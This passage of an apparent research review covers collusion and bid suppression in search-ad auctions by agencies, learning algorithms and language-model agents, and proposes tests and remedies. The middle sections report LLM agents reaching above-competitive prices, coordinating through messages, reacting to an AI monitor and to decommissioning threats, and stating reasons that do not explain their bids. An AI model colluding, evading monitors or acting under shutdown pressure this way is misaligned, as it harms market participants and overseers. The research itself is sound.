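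The choice of clients also matters. If the agency instead bid for the advertisers with values of 5 and 4, its clients would hold neighbouring positions. It could then lower the second bid from 3.15 to just above 2.3, which would immediately save its top client 17 and leave revenue at 79, without any independent advertiser changing its bid. Low-ranked clients are also useful to an agency, because a lower bid near the bottom of the page can reduce every price above it.

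Competition between agencies only partly solves the problem. An agency bidding for everyone except the advertiser with a value of 3 would reduce revenue to 60. If one agency bid for the top two advertisers and another for the bottom two, revenue would be 78 under the same rules. The paper gives 88, but that is the revenue if the second advertiser bids independently. If one agency has the first and fourth advertisers and the other has the second and fifth, no stable set of bids exists, so bids would probably cycle, as they did in Overture's first-price auction.

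### Learning agents with two clients

In their 2024 experiments, Decarolis and colleagues let one agent bid for the advertisers with the highest and third-highest values and rewarded it with the two advertisers' combined profit. The table compares revenue from these runs with revenue from separate agents. The equilibrium column is for an agency that hides its coordination.

| Auction | Agency equilibrium | Q-learners, separate | Q-learners, agency | Neural networks, separate | Neural networks, agency |
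|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three advertisers | 6 | 9.15 | 10.00 | 10.46 | 7.88 |
| Five advertisers | 86 | 98.06 | 94.89 | 90.82 | 83.76 |
| Four advertisers | 330 | 403.6 | 362.03 | 344.30 | 329.43 |
| Steep clicks | 970 | 884.7 | 887.05 | 827.23 | 803.38 |
| Close values | 15 | 52.36 | 52.26 | 37.59 | 34.01 |

With neural networks, revenue fell in every auction, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the five-advertiser auction overlap (77.01 to 90.43 with the agency, 88.48 to 93.16 without), and the agency's interval for three advertisers is wide (1.21 to 14.55).

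With an agency, Q-learners brought in clearly less revenue only in the auctions with four or five advertisers. In the five-advertiser auction, the share of runs with the ads in the right order fell from 93 to 42 percent, and the share ending at a Nash equilibrium fell from 87.5 to 26 percent. This suggests the agents had learned poorly, which may explain part of the change in revenue. The agency's table has about 63 million entries if it has a column for every pair of bids, but the agents trained for only 1.5 million rounds. The agency runs also used 13 possible bids and a learning rate of 0.2, while the separate agents had 25 bids and a rate of 0.5. Separate Q-learners that trained ten times as long brought in revenue of 92.1, less than the agency did.

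The Q-learning agency gained so little because its top client's price went up. Its second client's average bid fell from 2.45 to 1.88, but the average bid of the independent advertiser above that client rose from 3.16 to 3.31, which raised the price the top client paid. With neural networks, the independent's average bid fell from 2.92 to 2.83.

The neural-network agency's reason for lowering its second client's bid is less clear. These networks account only for the current auction, where that bid affects the independent's price and not the top client's. During training, however, the two clients must sometimes have held neighbouring positions, where a lower bid from one would have immediately reduced the other's price. Testing clients that normally rank next to each other would give the agent a clearer incentive to coordinate.

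### Evidence from real search auctions

*From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2021) studied nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. Decarolis and Rovigatti linked about 6,000 large US advertisers to their agencies and agency networks from 2014 to 2017, and grouped keywords into about 26,000 markets by meaning and by which advertisers bid on them. They asked whether Google earned less in markets where fewer agency networks controlled the bidding.

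Directly comparing prices with concentration could mislead, because a keyword that becomes popular might attract advertisers that all hire the same specialist agency. Prices and concentration would then rise together. Decarolis and Rovigatti therefore used 21 acquisitions and two divestments of agencies. When a network bought an agency, concentration increased most in markets where the network and the agency already had many clients. The network probably did not buy the agency because of the prices it expected in any one of those markets.

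They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. The mergers raised the index by an average of 245 points in the markets they affected, which reduced Google's revenue by an estimated 11.3 percent (roughly 5.5 to 17 percent, based on the standard error). Without the merger-based method, the estimate is about half as large.

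The same increase in concentration lowered the average price per click by about 3 percent. Their estimated effects on search volume and the number of keywords were also negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it isn't clear where the rest of the lost revenue came from. They had no direct revenue data, so they calculated revenue from average prices, search volumes and typical click rates.

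A network could also lower prices without coordinating bids. It could divide keywords between its clients, or show their ads at different times and in different places so that they never compete. After mergers, advertisers bid less often on rivals' brand names. A large network might also bargain with Google. The study is good evidence that concentration among agencies reduces the search engine's revenue, but it can't show how much of that loss comes from lower bids within an auction.

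Decarolis and colleagues had individual bids for their 2023 study, from the internal records of a large search engine in 2010 and 2011. They chose 71 keywords on which one agency bid for exactly two advertisers. Their test runs the benchmark recursion backwards to find the value per click that a bid implies:

$$\hat v_i = \frac{x_{i-1} b_i - x_i b_{i+1}}{x_{i-1} - x_i}.$$

In the five-advertiser example, a competitive bid of 2.3 implies a value of 3, the third advertiser's true value. The agency's hidden bid of 1.8 implies a value of 2, the same as that of the independent advertiser below. Its open bid of 1.6 implies a value of 1.6. The hidden bid can't be detected from a single auction, because two advertisers might have the same value. But search engines adjust bids by quality scores, which change from auction to auction. If the implied values stay equal as the scores change, coordination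 is the more likely explanation.

They classified 36 keywords as hidden coordination, 3 as open coordination and 32 as competitive. They estimated that competitive bidding would have raised revenue on the hidden-coordination keywords by at most 7.9 percent, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 10.4 percent. About three quarters of the difference came from payments by independent advertisers, who may therefore have saved more than the agencies' clients. But the test assumes that competing advertisers bid at the benchmark, so it could misclassify a low-revenue static equilibrium as coordination.

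### When the platform supplies the agent

An agency that serves its clients wants low prices, but a search engine that bids for advertisers also collects what they pay. Decarolis and Rovigatti mention Google's own bidding tools, higher minimum prices and fewer ad positions as possible responses to powerful agencies. In an American Economic Association summary of their study, Decarolis warns that bidding tools like Google's could help platforms keep their monopoly power.

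A shared agent can therefore raise the search engine's revenue instead of lowering it, as Decarolis and colleagues found in their 2025 study of platform-owned bidding. Anyone testing a shared agent should record whose profit it maximizes and what data it has that the other agents don't.

### Agents that maximize value

Many autobidders try to win as much value as possible without spending more than that value in total, rather than maximizing profit. Such an agent can bid above its value in a Vickrey auction, using savings from cheap purchases to pay for expensive ones. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a group of these agents in repeated Vickrey auctions. In each round, the member with the highest value bids against outsiders and the rest bid zero.

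Coordination has a cost as well as a benefit. Members stop driving up each other's prices, but a member that bids above its value may now beat an outsider at a loss, when another member would otherwise have outbid it. Let $v_{(1)}$ and $v_{(2)}$ be the group's two highest values and $d$ the highest outside bid. The condition for every member to gain is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(v_{(2)} - d)^+ - (d - v_{(1)})^+\bigr] \ge 0,$$

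where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If it holds, each of $N$ members earns on average at least $\Delta/N$ more profit per round, whatever algorithm it uses, as long as the algorithm never bids below value. With four members, and all values and outside bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ is 1/6 and each member gains at least 1/24 per round. If $\Delta$ is negative, coordination makes the members worse off with at least one such algorithm.

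Guan and colleagues also prove that coordination never lowers the group's total value in the long run when its members use a common type of autobidder, which bids more aggressively after earning a surplus. These agents spend what they save on winning more auctions. If the spending limit binds, their total payments eventually match the value they win, so coordination needn't reduce what they pay the seller, and a test based only on low revenue could miss it.

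The theory covers one item at a time and assumes that outside bids don't respond to the group, although those responses matter a great deal under GSP. The result for individual members also requires their values to follow the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the group can still gain as a whole, but some members may lose.

### Separating common control from tacit collusion

The most direct test is to split the shared agent into one agent per client and train them again. The possible bids, learning rate and number of updates per table entry should stay the same, unlike in the 2024 experiments. If bids rise after the split, common control was keeping them low. A second check is to repeat both versions without memory and without foresight. An agency with neighbouring clients should still bid low, because low bids save it money in the current auction, whereas threats need both memory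 and foresight. This check is inconclusive if an independent ranks between the clients under GSP, because the agency then gains only when the independent responds in later rounds.

The timing of losses in a forced-deviation test also helps distinguish a shared agent from tacit collusion. If the top two advertisers share an agent and a tester raises the second bid from just above 2.3 to 3.15, the agent loses 17 in that same auction. Under tacit collusion, an agent that makes a profitable deviation gains first and loses only when its rivals respond.

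A tester can detect common control by calculating regret both for each advertiser and for the shared agent. In the three-advertiser example with bids of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the middle-value advertiser has high regret, but an agent bidding for all three has none, because no other bids would raise their combined profit. Low individual regret doesn't rule out a shared agent, however. In the five-advertiser example with revenue of 86, no advertiser could gain by changing only its own bid in a single auction, as long as the top bid is at least 2.9.

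In such cases, a tester can compare the value implied by a client's bid with the client's true value, which is known in a simulation. In the five-advertiser experiments, the Q-learners' average bids imply a value of 3.26 for the third advertiser when it has its own agent and 1.94 when it shares one. With neural networks, the implied value falls from 2.96 to 2.42. The Q-learning agency was therefore bidding less for this advertiser, its second client, even though revenue fell only slightly.

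## Testing language models as bidders

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on text that includes auction theory, so even its first bid can be a good one, whereas a Q-learner starts from scratch. The model gets the rules and its goal from a written prompt. It can give reasons for its bids, and it can message its rivals if the tester provides a channel. The model itself doesn't change between rounds in these experiments, so it can learn about its rivals only from the next prompt, which usually includes a record of recent rounds and some notes it wrote for itself.

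Results from language models are harder to interpret because a good bid may come from recall of training data instead of learning, and a low bid may come from a single phrase in the prompt.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put language models into a GSP auction. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* comes close, with small reasoning models as bidders, but it doesn't use GSP prices. The existing evidence comes from single-item auctions, a simulated commodity market and pricing games. It is useful for designing a GSP test, but we can't predict the result from it.

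### How close single bids come to the truth

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in seven auction formats. The formats combined first-price, second-price and rising-clock rules with different assumptions about bidders' values. In the simplest formats, three copies of one model competed for an item, each with its own value between 0 and 49. Each copy was instructed to maximize expected profit and made one bid.

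The table shows how far bids were, on average, from the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid. In the second-price (Vickrey) auction, the correct bid is the truthful one. Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human figures from the summary statistics of older laboratory studies, so small differences from those figures mean little.

| Bidder | Error, second-price | Error, first-price | Usual error in second-price |
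|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 24.8% | Too high |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 27.6% | Too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 24.1% | Too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 27.1% | Too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 38.2% | Too low |

Like people, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did much better in the second-price auction than in the first-price one, but their mistakes were less similar to people's. In the laboratory study, 67 percent of people's second-price bids were above value and only 6 percent below. When GPT-4o missed by more than 2 percent, it bid too low 81 percent of the time. Testers therefore shouldn't use these models to predict how far, or in which direction, human advertisers would stray from truthful bids.

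GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly. But it failed to complete any of the rising-clock auctions, because it stated the best strategy instead of answering at each price. Researchers should count such missing bids separately, since recording them as zero would make them look like bid suppression.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, studied why models underbid by asking GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B to write a short plan before each bid. The most common plan in the second-price auction was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o applied this plan whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. It bid between 82 and 88 percent of its value in all three cases, although the third-price rule calls for bids above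 value.

These results probably don't describe newer models. Zhu and colleagues also ran GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and describe more capable models as already close to truthful. About 45 percent of the newer models' plans included an explanation of why a truthful bid is safe, compared with 2.7 percent in the main group. Under GSP, however, a model that associates "second-price" with truthful bidding might bid its full value even though that isn't the best strategy.

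### Prices and bids in repeated play

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents play the two-firm pricing game that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. Each run lasted 300 rounds. The agents saw the last 100 rounds and their own notes, and were instructed to maximize long-run profit. Nothing in the prompt suggested cooperating or punishing a rival.

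Fish and colleagues compared two prompts in 21 runs each. One included the statement that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Agents given this prompt settled at an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The other prompt instead repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability. Agents given that prompt charged even more, and their combined profit came close to the monopoly level.

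In February 2026 they repeated the second prompt with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Prices were still high, averaging 1.79, and profits were 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues call this collusion, using a broad definition that covers any above-competitive prices that learning algorithms reach without human design. Their evidence that the agents punish price cuts is fairly weak. Under the prompt with the higher prices, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with an agent cutting its own price by only about 0.01 in the next round. That is consistent with mild punishment, but it doesn't show that undercutting would have been unprofitable.

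They also ran a first-price auction between two GPT-4 agents with equal values. After each round, the winner learned the lowest bid that would have won and the loser learned the winning bid. The prompts differed in one clause:

- With a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, each agent earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value per round. The two profits together imply an average price of about 77 percent of value.
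- With a reminder that higher bids win more often, each earned 0.6 percent, for a price of about 99 percent of value.

There were only 12 runs with each prompt, all from March 2024, and newer models may well bid differently. But the comparison is a warning for any GSP test, because one true and apparently harmless clause in the prompt changed the seller's revenue by more than a fifth.

### Messages, oversight and pressure

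In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let agents talk to each other. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 dollars to a seller and 100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. In the base version, every seller could send one message per round to the other sellers. All the agents in the table used GPT-4.1.

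| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 86.18 to 89.69 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 88.06 to 92.87 | 451 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 | 85.15 to 87.30 | 365 |
| Messages and urgency | 96.26 | 95.84 to 96.60 | 378 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | 96.16 | 95.65 to 96.55 | 450 |

With messages, sellers asked for higher prices and their written reasoning showed more attempts to coordinate. The rise in trade prices is less certain, since the intervals overlap. Profit didn't rise. The averages imply roughly 40 trades with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150, so the sellers seem to have lost many sales by asking too much.

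In the oversight condition, another AI agent read the messages and sellers risked losing their licences, and trade prices fell. In the urgency condition, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission agents with poor profit margins, and prices jumped to about 96. Adding oversight to urgency made almost no difference. Someone writing a prompt for an advertising agent could easily create similar pressure by accident, for instance by threatening to replace the agent if costs rise.

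Agrawal and colleagues treat 90 dollars as the competitive price, but with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between 80 and 100 dollars would clear this market. A price above 90 therefore isn't evidence of collusion by itself. They found that sellers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers more than sellers using GPT-4.1 did. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones could be more willing to collude or more cautious about it.

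### Markets with different models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models in a pricing game with four firms, where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning at the lowest setting. There were 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. These are six of them:

| Models running the four firms | Profit gain, as share of the gap from competition to monopoly | Average price | Runs that settled |
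|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

GPT-5 nano's prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, so its negative score doesn't mean that it competed. In an ad auction, bids could similarly drift up or down.

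Mixing models had no consistent effect. The market with one of each was less collusive than the average single-model market, but Claude and Gemini together did better than either did in a single-model market. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied firms that choose quantities instead of prices, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Lee, pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Forbidding collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it, but an external enforcement system did.

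Much of Lee's result depends on how the models start. In all 220 cases for each model, Gemini agents opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude agents at exactly 2.50. They adjusted for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini cut its own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time and Claude 18 percent. If all firms were charging the monopoly price, one that dropped to 1.50 alone would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Because the agents so rarely responded to undercutting, the high prices look more like inertia than like collusion enforced by threats, although Lee didn't force any price cuts to check.

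These models were current in September 2026, but they were cheap ones with little reasoning. The ranking probably won't hold for the strongest models, and Lee also expects it to be short-lived.

### Setting up a GSP test

The prompt should explain the payment rule in plain words without naming the auction. It should also avoid published examples, such as the one from Edelman and colleagues with three advertisers and values of 10, 4 and 2, because a model may have seen them in training.

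Suppose instead that the values are 7.30, 5.10 and 2.90, the two positions bring 40 and 24 clicks, and bids are in whole cents from 0.01. The recursion for the competitive benchmark gives the middle-value advertiser a bid of

$$5.10 - \tfrac{24}{40}(5.10 - 2.90) = 3.78.$$

This is how some simple bidding habits would show up:

| Bidding habit | Second and third bids, GSP | GSP revenue | VCG revenue |
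|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark under GSP, truthful under VCG | 3.78, 2.90 | 220.8 | 220.8 |
| Truthful in both | 5.10, 2.90 | 273.6 | 220.8 |
| 80 percent of value in both | 4.08, 2.32 | 218.9 | 176.6 |
| Lowest static equilibrium in each | 2.90, 0.01 | 116.2 | 46.9 |

A model that always bids 80 percent of its value would come within 1 percent of the benchmark under GSP, even though it ignores the auction's incentives. The VCG control makes this detectable, because the same bidding rule lowers revenue there by a fifth. This is a realistic risk with older models, given how GPT-4o bid in Zhu and colleagues' auctions.

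The example can also be used to detect a model that bids truthfully by default. If all three advertisers bid their values under GSP, the high-value advertiser earns 88 in the top position but could earn 105.6 in the second. Truthful bidding is therefore not an equilibrium in this example, although it is in the usual three-advertiser example.

Each run should use new values and clicks and keep them fixed throughout. Fish and colleagues also varied the size of the currency unit, in case it affected the model. A few extra runs with the published numbers would help measure recall. If a model bids 1.6 and 1 in the first round of these runs but misses the benchmark on new numbers of similar difficulty, it is probably remembering the answer. A strong model might also work out the benchmark from the rules, so the results should list first-round bids separately from bids after many rounds.

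The basic prompt should give the advertiser's value, the clicks, the rules and the goal of maximizing total profit, and say that the number of rounds is unknown. It shouldn't offer advice. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, asking models to think about their opponents' actions raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93, and asking them to be risk-averse raised it from $3.20 to $4.71. A reminder that lower bids mean lower payments would be misleading under GSP, where winners don't pay their own bids. The test needs at least three neutral versions of the prompt, with results reported separately for each.

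**Bid history.** One set of runs should show the agent all bids from the last 100 rounds, and another should show only its own bids, positions, clicks and prices. This matches the comparison between full-information and limited-information Q-learners. Both sets should let agents keep notes. When Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices as a monopolist, it found the best price in all 12 runs with notes, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased the notes between rounds.

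A tester can set a Q-learner's discount factor to zero, but a language model has no such setting. Asking it to care less about the future may not work. When Fish and colleagues added an instruction to prefer earlier profits, average prices stayed at 1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans. A better control is to use a new copy of the model in every round, show it the history, and tell it that it will bid only once. A second version of this control leaves out the history to remove memory too.

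About 200 rounds per run should be enough to start with, using the last 50 for the results. In Lee's pilot, runs that settled had nearly the same outcomes at 200 rounds as at 300. With three advertisers and 20 runs, each condition would require 12,000 model calls. Testing both auctions, both kinds of history, and messages on and off makes eight conditions, or 96,000 calls for each model and prompt. Lee made 176,000 calls. Rounds within a run are closely related, so each run counts as one observation, however many rounds it contains.

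Agents should not be able to exchange messages in the main runs, because an agreement reached by message is explicit rather than tacit collusion. In a second version, each agent could send one message per round, which its rivals would read before the next round. A third version could deliver messages from an unrelated run. If bids fall as much in the third version as in the second, having a channel affects the agents more than anything they agree on.

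The forced-deviation test also works for language models, and is easier to repeat because a tester can restart a run from any saved round. Because the same prompt can produce different bids each time, the tester should continue each saved round many times, with and without the forced bid, and compare the averages. Some runs should also mix models from different providers.

### Using stated reasons as evidence

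In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, models' plans were a good guide to their bids. When a plan named an amount, the correlation with the actual bid was between 0.97 and 0.99. The plans were much less useful for explaining why bids changed. Adding a short explanation that a bid decides whether you win, and not what you pay, reduced the average error from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars, yet none of the 600 plans repeated the idea. Asking for worst-case reasoning increased the share of plans with such language from 2 to 43 percent but did not clearly change bids.

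Counting suspicious words in a model's notes is no more reliable. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek's notes mentioned collusion in 34 percent of cases, more than Claude's or Gemini's, but firms earned far less in the DeepSeek markets. Asking a model about its intentions may not help either. In October 2024, ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it wouldn't help a seller collude.

Fish and colleagues made better use of the notes by restarting their pricing runs from early rounds and replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. When the replacement sentence was about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038. They erased the agent's other notes in both cases, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

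In a GSP test, researchers could give some copies of a settled agent a note that rivals respond to higher bids by raising their own. Other copies could get a note that rivals ignore the agent's bids, or a note about something irrelevant. If only the first note lowers bids, expecting retaliation can hold this agent's bids down. The forced-deviation test can show whether its rivals would actually retaliate.

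## Changing the auction or the agents to restore competitive bids

Low bids have several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, a penalty for retaliation won't raise the bid of a losing advertiser that has no reason to bid higher. Some remedies also change what competitive advertisers would pay, so a tester has to recalculate that benchmark before judging whether the remedy worked.

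### A bidder that bids at random

In the 2024 paper with six auctions, Decarolis and colleagues added a bidder that bid at random in every round. They took the idea from Hashimoto's theoretical work, which used such a bidder to rule out implausible GSP equilibria. Suppose an advertiser with a value of 2 usually wins against a rival bid of 1. Without the random bidder, it earns the same from any bid above 1. If the random bidder sometimes bids 1.5, an advertiser bidding 1.4 loses an auction it could have won at a profit, so it has a reason to bid closer to its value.

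With the random bidder, the real advertisers' bids were in the order of their values in every Q-learning run of all six auctions. Revenue rose in every auction, from 98.06 to 124.69 in the one with five advertisers. But an extra bidder raises prices even if the others don't change their bids. In the next table, the revenues for unchanged bids and for truthful VCG are calculated from the average bids, the values and the auction rules.

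| Auction | Revenue before | Unchanged bids plus random bidder | Revenue after learning | Truthful VCG with random bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.04 | 3.07 |
| Three advertisers | 9.15 | 12.1 | 13.74 | 12.7 |
| Five advertisers | 98.06 | 109.2 | 124.69 | 110.8 |

In the one-position auction, most of the increase would have happened without any learning, though the agents did end up bidding almost truthfully, at 1.93 and 0.96. In the five-advertiser auction, more than half of the increase came from higher bids, but these took revenue well past the new benchmark of 110.8. Poor learning could explain the overshoot. If the agents also remembered the random bidder's bids, their tables had 25 times as many entries as before, and the tables were already too large. The small neural networks, which don't use a table, brought in 112.03.

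The revenue includes the random bidder's payments. At the average bids in the one-position auction, the random bidder wins 40 percent of the rounds and pays about half of the revenue. A search engine that supplied this bidder would be paying itself, and would collect only about 1.45 from real advertisers, compared with 1.3 before the bidder was added. The real advertisers would also lose the clicks that the random bidder won. With five advertisers, the random bidder pays about 20 of the 124.69 in revenue.

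A search engine that secretly bid in its own auction would have trouble defending this to advertisers. But Decarolis and colleagues point out that some real advertisers may bid randomly while they explore a market. The experiment may therefore be more useful as a test of how well low bids persist when some bids are random than as a remedy for them.

### Randomized truthful auctions

*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the seller occasionally allocate the item at random. Unlike a random bidder, this gives the losing advertiser more chances to win. The paper studies repeated single-item auctions between agents that keep the same values, never bid above them, and learn after each round what every bid would have earned.

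"Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents" first extends Kolumbus and Nisan's result about losing bidders to all truthful auctions that don't use randomness. If the two agents use multiplicative weights and the loser doesn't learn faster than the winner, the loser's average bid stays below its value. If the loser learns much faster, it can discover that its truthful bid is best while the winner is still making low bids. A seller can't count on this, because it doesn't choose the agents' learning rates.

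The remedy is an auction in which a truthful bid earns strictly more than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. In their "staircase" auction, with bids between 0 and 1, the seller picks one of two bidders at random and gives it the item with a probability equal to its bid. The seller could do this by drawing a random price between 0 and 1 and selling if the bid is at least that high. A bidder with value $v$ that bids $b$ then earns on average

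$$\frac{1}{2}\left(vb - \frac{b^2}{2}\right),$$

which is highest at $b=v$. An advertiser with a value of 0.5 loses about 0.016 per auction by bidding 0.25, even if its rival always bids 1. In a Vickrey auction, it would lose nothing.

If the seller always uses the staircase auction and bidders with values of 1 and 0.5 bid truthfully, the item goes unsold a quarter of the time and goes to the low-value bidder another quarter. Revenue averages 0.31, compared with 0.5 in a truthful Vickrey auction. The seller can instead use the staircase auction for a small share $q$ of auctions and run a Vickrey auction for the rest. Truthful bids are still strictly best in this mixture, and Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based agents eventually learn to make them. The mixture also removes almost all of the advertiser's incentive to misstate its value to its own agent.

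With a smaller $q$, the seller loses less to random allocations, but the losing agent learns more slowly. Over $T$ auctions, the loss from random allocations grows in proportion to $qT$. Agents with a standard learning rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ need roughly $\sqrt{T}/q$ auctions to learn, and the seller loses revenue until they do. The best $q$ is about $T^{-1/4}$, which makes both losses grow as $T^{3/4}$. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that no single truthful auction can improve on this rate.

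The seller does better by running only the staircase auction at first, then switching permanently to Vickrey at a time fixed in advance. The loss then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. For a million auctions, this reduces the growth term from about 32,000 to about 1,000. However, the bound for the switching schedule also grows with the square of the number of bid steps. With 20 steps, that multiplies it by 400, so the guarantee may not be useful even over a million auctions.

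The theory doesn't cover agents with foresight. Q-learners might also forget the truthful bid after the switch. A few random allocations don't make the other auctions truthful, so a search engine that uses GSP would first have to adopt something like VCG. It would also have to accept that some clicks go to the wrong advertiser.

### Reserve prices

A reserve price is the least an advertiser can pay per click. The search engine ignores bids below it, and an advertiser with no valid bid below its own pays the reserve. The reserve limits how far prices can fall, whether the cause is collusion, a low-revenue equilibrium or a losing agent that bids at random.

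In the three-advertiser GSP example, a reserve price of 1 wouldn't change the competitive revenue of 10. But the second position would cost at least 1 per click, so the lowest static equilibrium would bring in 7 instead of 5.4. If the full-information agents still settled on a second bid of 1.2, revenue would be 8 instead of 7.2.

A reserve $r$ between 1 and 2 keeps out the low-value advertiser, and the recursion now starts from the reserve. The middle-value advertiser's competitive bid becomes

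$$2 - \tfrac{2}{5}(2-r) = 1.2 + 0.4r,$$

and the search engine collects $6+4r$. In the lowest static equilibrium, the middle-value advertiser bids $r$, for revenue of $7r$. Above 2, only the high-value advertiser remains.

| Reserve price | Lowest static revenue | Competitive revenue | Total value of clicks sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 19 |
| 1.2 | 8.4 | 10.8 | 19 |
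| 1.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 19 |
| 2.8 | 14 | 14 | 15 |

A reserve of 1.2 would therefore raise revenue even if everyone already bid competitively. A tester who compared revenue only with the old benchmark of 10 might mistake the reserve's effect for better learning. The search engine also has to estimate the advertisers' values, and if it sets the reserve too high, positions go unsold.

Under standard conditions, a Vickrey auction with a suitable reserve price earns the most revenue from fully rational bidders whose values come from the same distribution. Aggarwal and colleagues show that this does not hold for learning agents. When both agents' values are above the reserve, the loser still bids below its value, which lowers the price the winner pays. Mixing the auction with random allocation can earn strictly more in the long run.

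In the simulated marketplace of *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, raising the reserve price had little effect while it was below the bids the agents had already settled on. When it reached those bids, the agents learned to bid below it, and the platform's revenue dropped sharply. But Zhao and Berman assume that if no bid meets the reserve, the platform still shows one of the two products in the top position for free, so the sellers lost nothing by bidding below it. If the platform left the position empty, they would lose the clicks it brings.

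Raising the sales commission increased the platform's profit in these simulations, although its advertising revenue generally fell. A search engine that only sells clicks has no sales commission to raise. It could adjust the quality scores it uses to rank ads so that coordinated bids work less well, which Decarolis and colleagues suggest but didn't test.

### Rules that the platform learns

A platform can train its own agent to find a rule instead of choosing a fixed one. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) did this in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* for a shopping site where Q-learning sellers set prices. The platform's agent sees the current prices and sets a threshold, and the site shows only sellers priced at or below it.

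The platform's agent has to judge a rule by how sellers behave after adapting to it, so each training episode has two phases. In the first, the sellers learn under the platform's current policy and the agent gets no reward. In the second, the agent's reward is the consumers' benefit from the resulting prices and choice of sellers. An agent rewarded from the start might favor rules that work only until the sellers adjust.

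Brero and colleagues prove that a fixed price threshold just above the sellers' cost would make nearly competitive prices the only equilibrium. But if the threshold is 1.05 and the cost rises from 1 to 1.10, no seller can appear without making a loss. The learned rules stayed effective when costs changed, and they outperformed rules that Johnson and colleagues had designed by hand. The method also worked without access to the sellers' Q-tables. But learned rules don't always help. Abada and Lambin had earlier trained a regulator for an electricity market, and it left welfare lower than under collusion.

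The hand-designed rules, which give more prominence to sellers with lower prices, may also have a lasting effect. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* trained sellers under two of these rules and then tested them in a market without the rules. Their profits exceeded the competitive level by 7 and 4 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, compared with 88 percent for sellers trained without any intervention.

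The closest equivalent in a GSP auction would be a reserve price that depends on current bids. Farsighted advertisers might then bid low to keep the reserve down. The choice of reward also matters more here than on the shopping site, because an agent rewarded for the search engine's revenue would have no reason to stop at the competitive level.

### Alibaba's minimum bids

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, runs both an advertising auction and the autobidders that compete in it. In *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021) first simulated two autobidders, each trying to win as much value as its budget allowed. They rewarded each autobidder either for the value it won or for the total value both won.

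With the largest budget, divided in three different ways, revenue was 69, 85 and 71 when agents were rewarded for their own results. It fell to 28, 26 and 30 when they cooperated, because they had learned to save their budgets by bidding low. But cooperation raised the total value won from 56–58 to 64, because ads more often went to the advertiser that valued them most rather than the one with more money.

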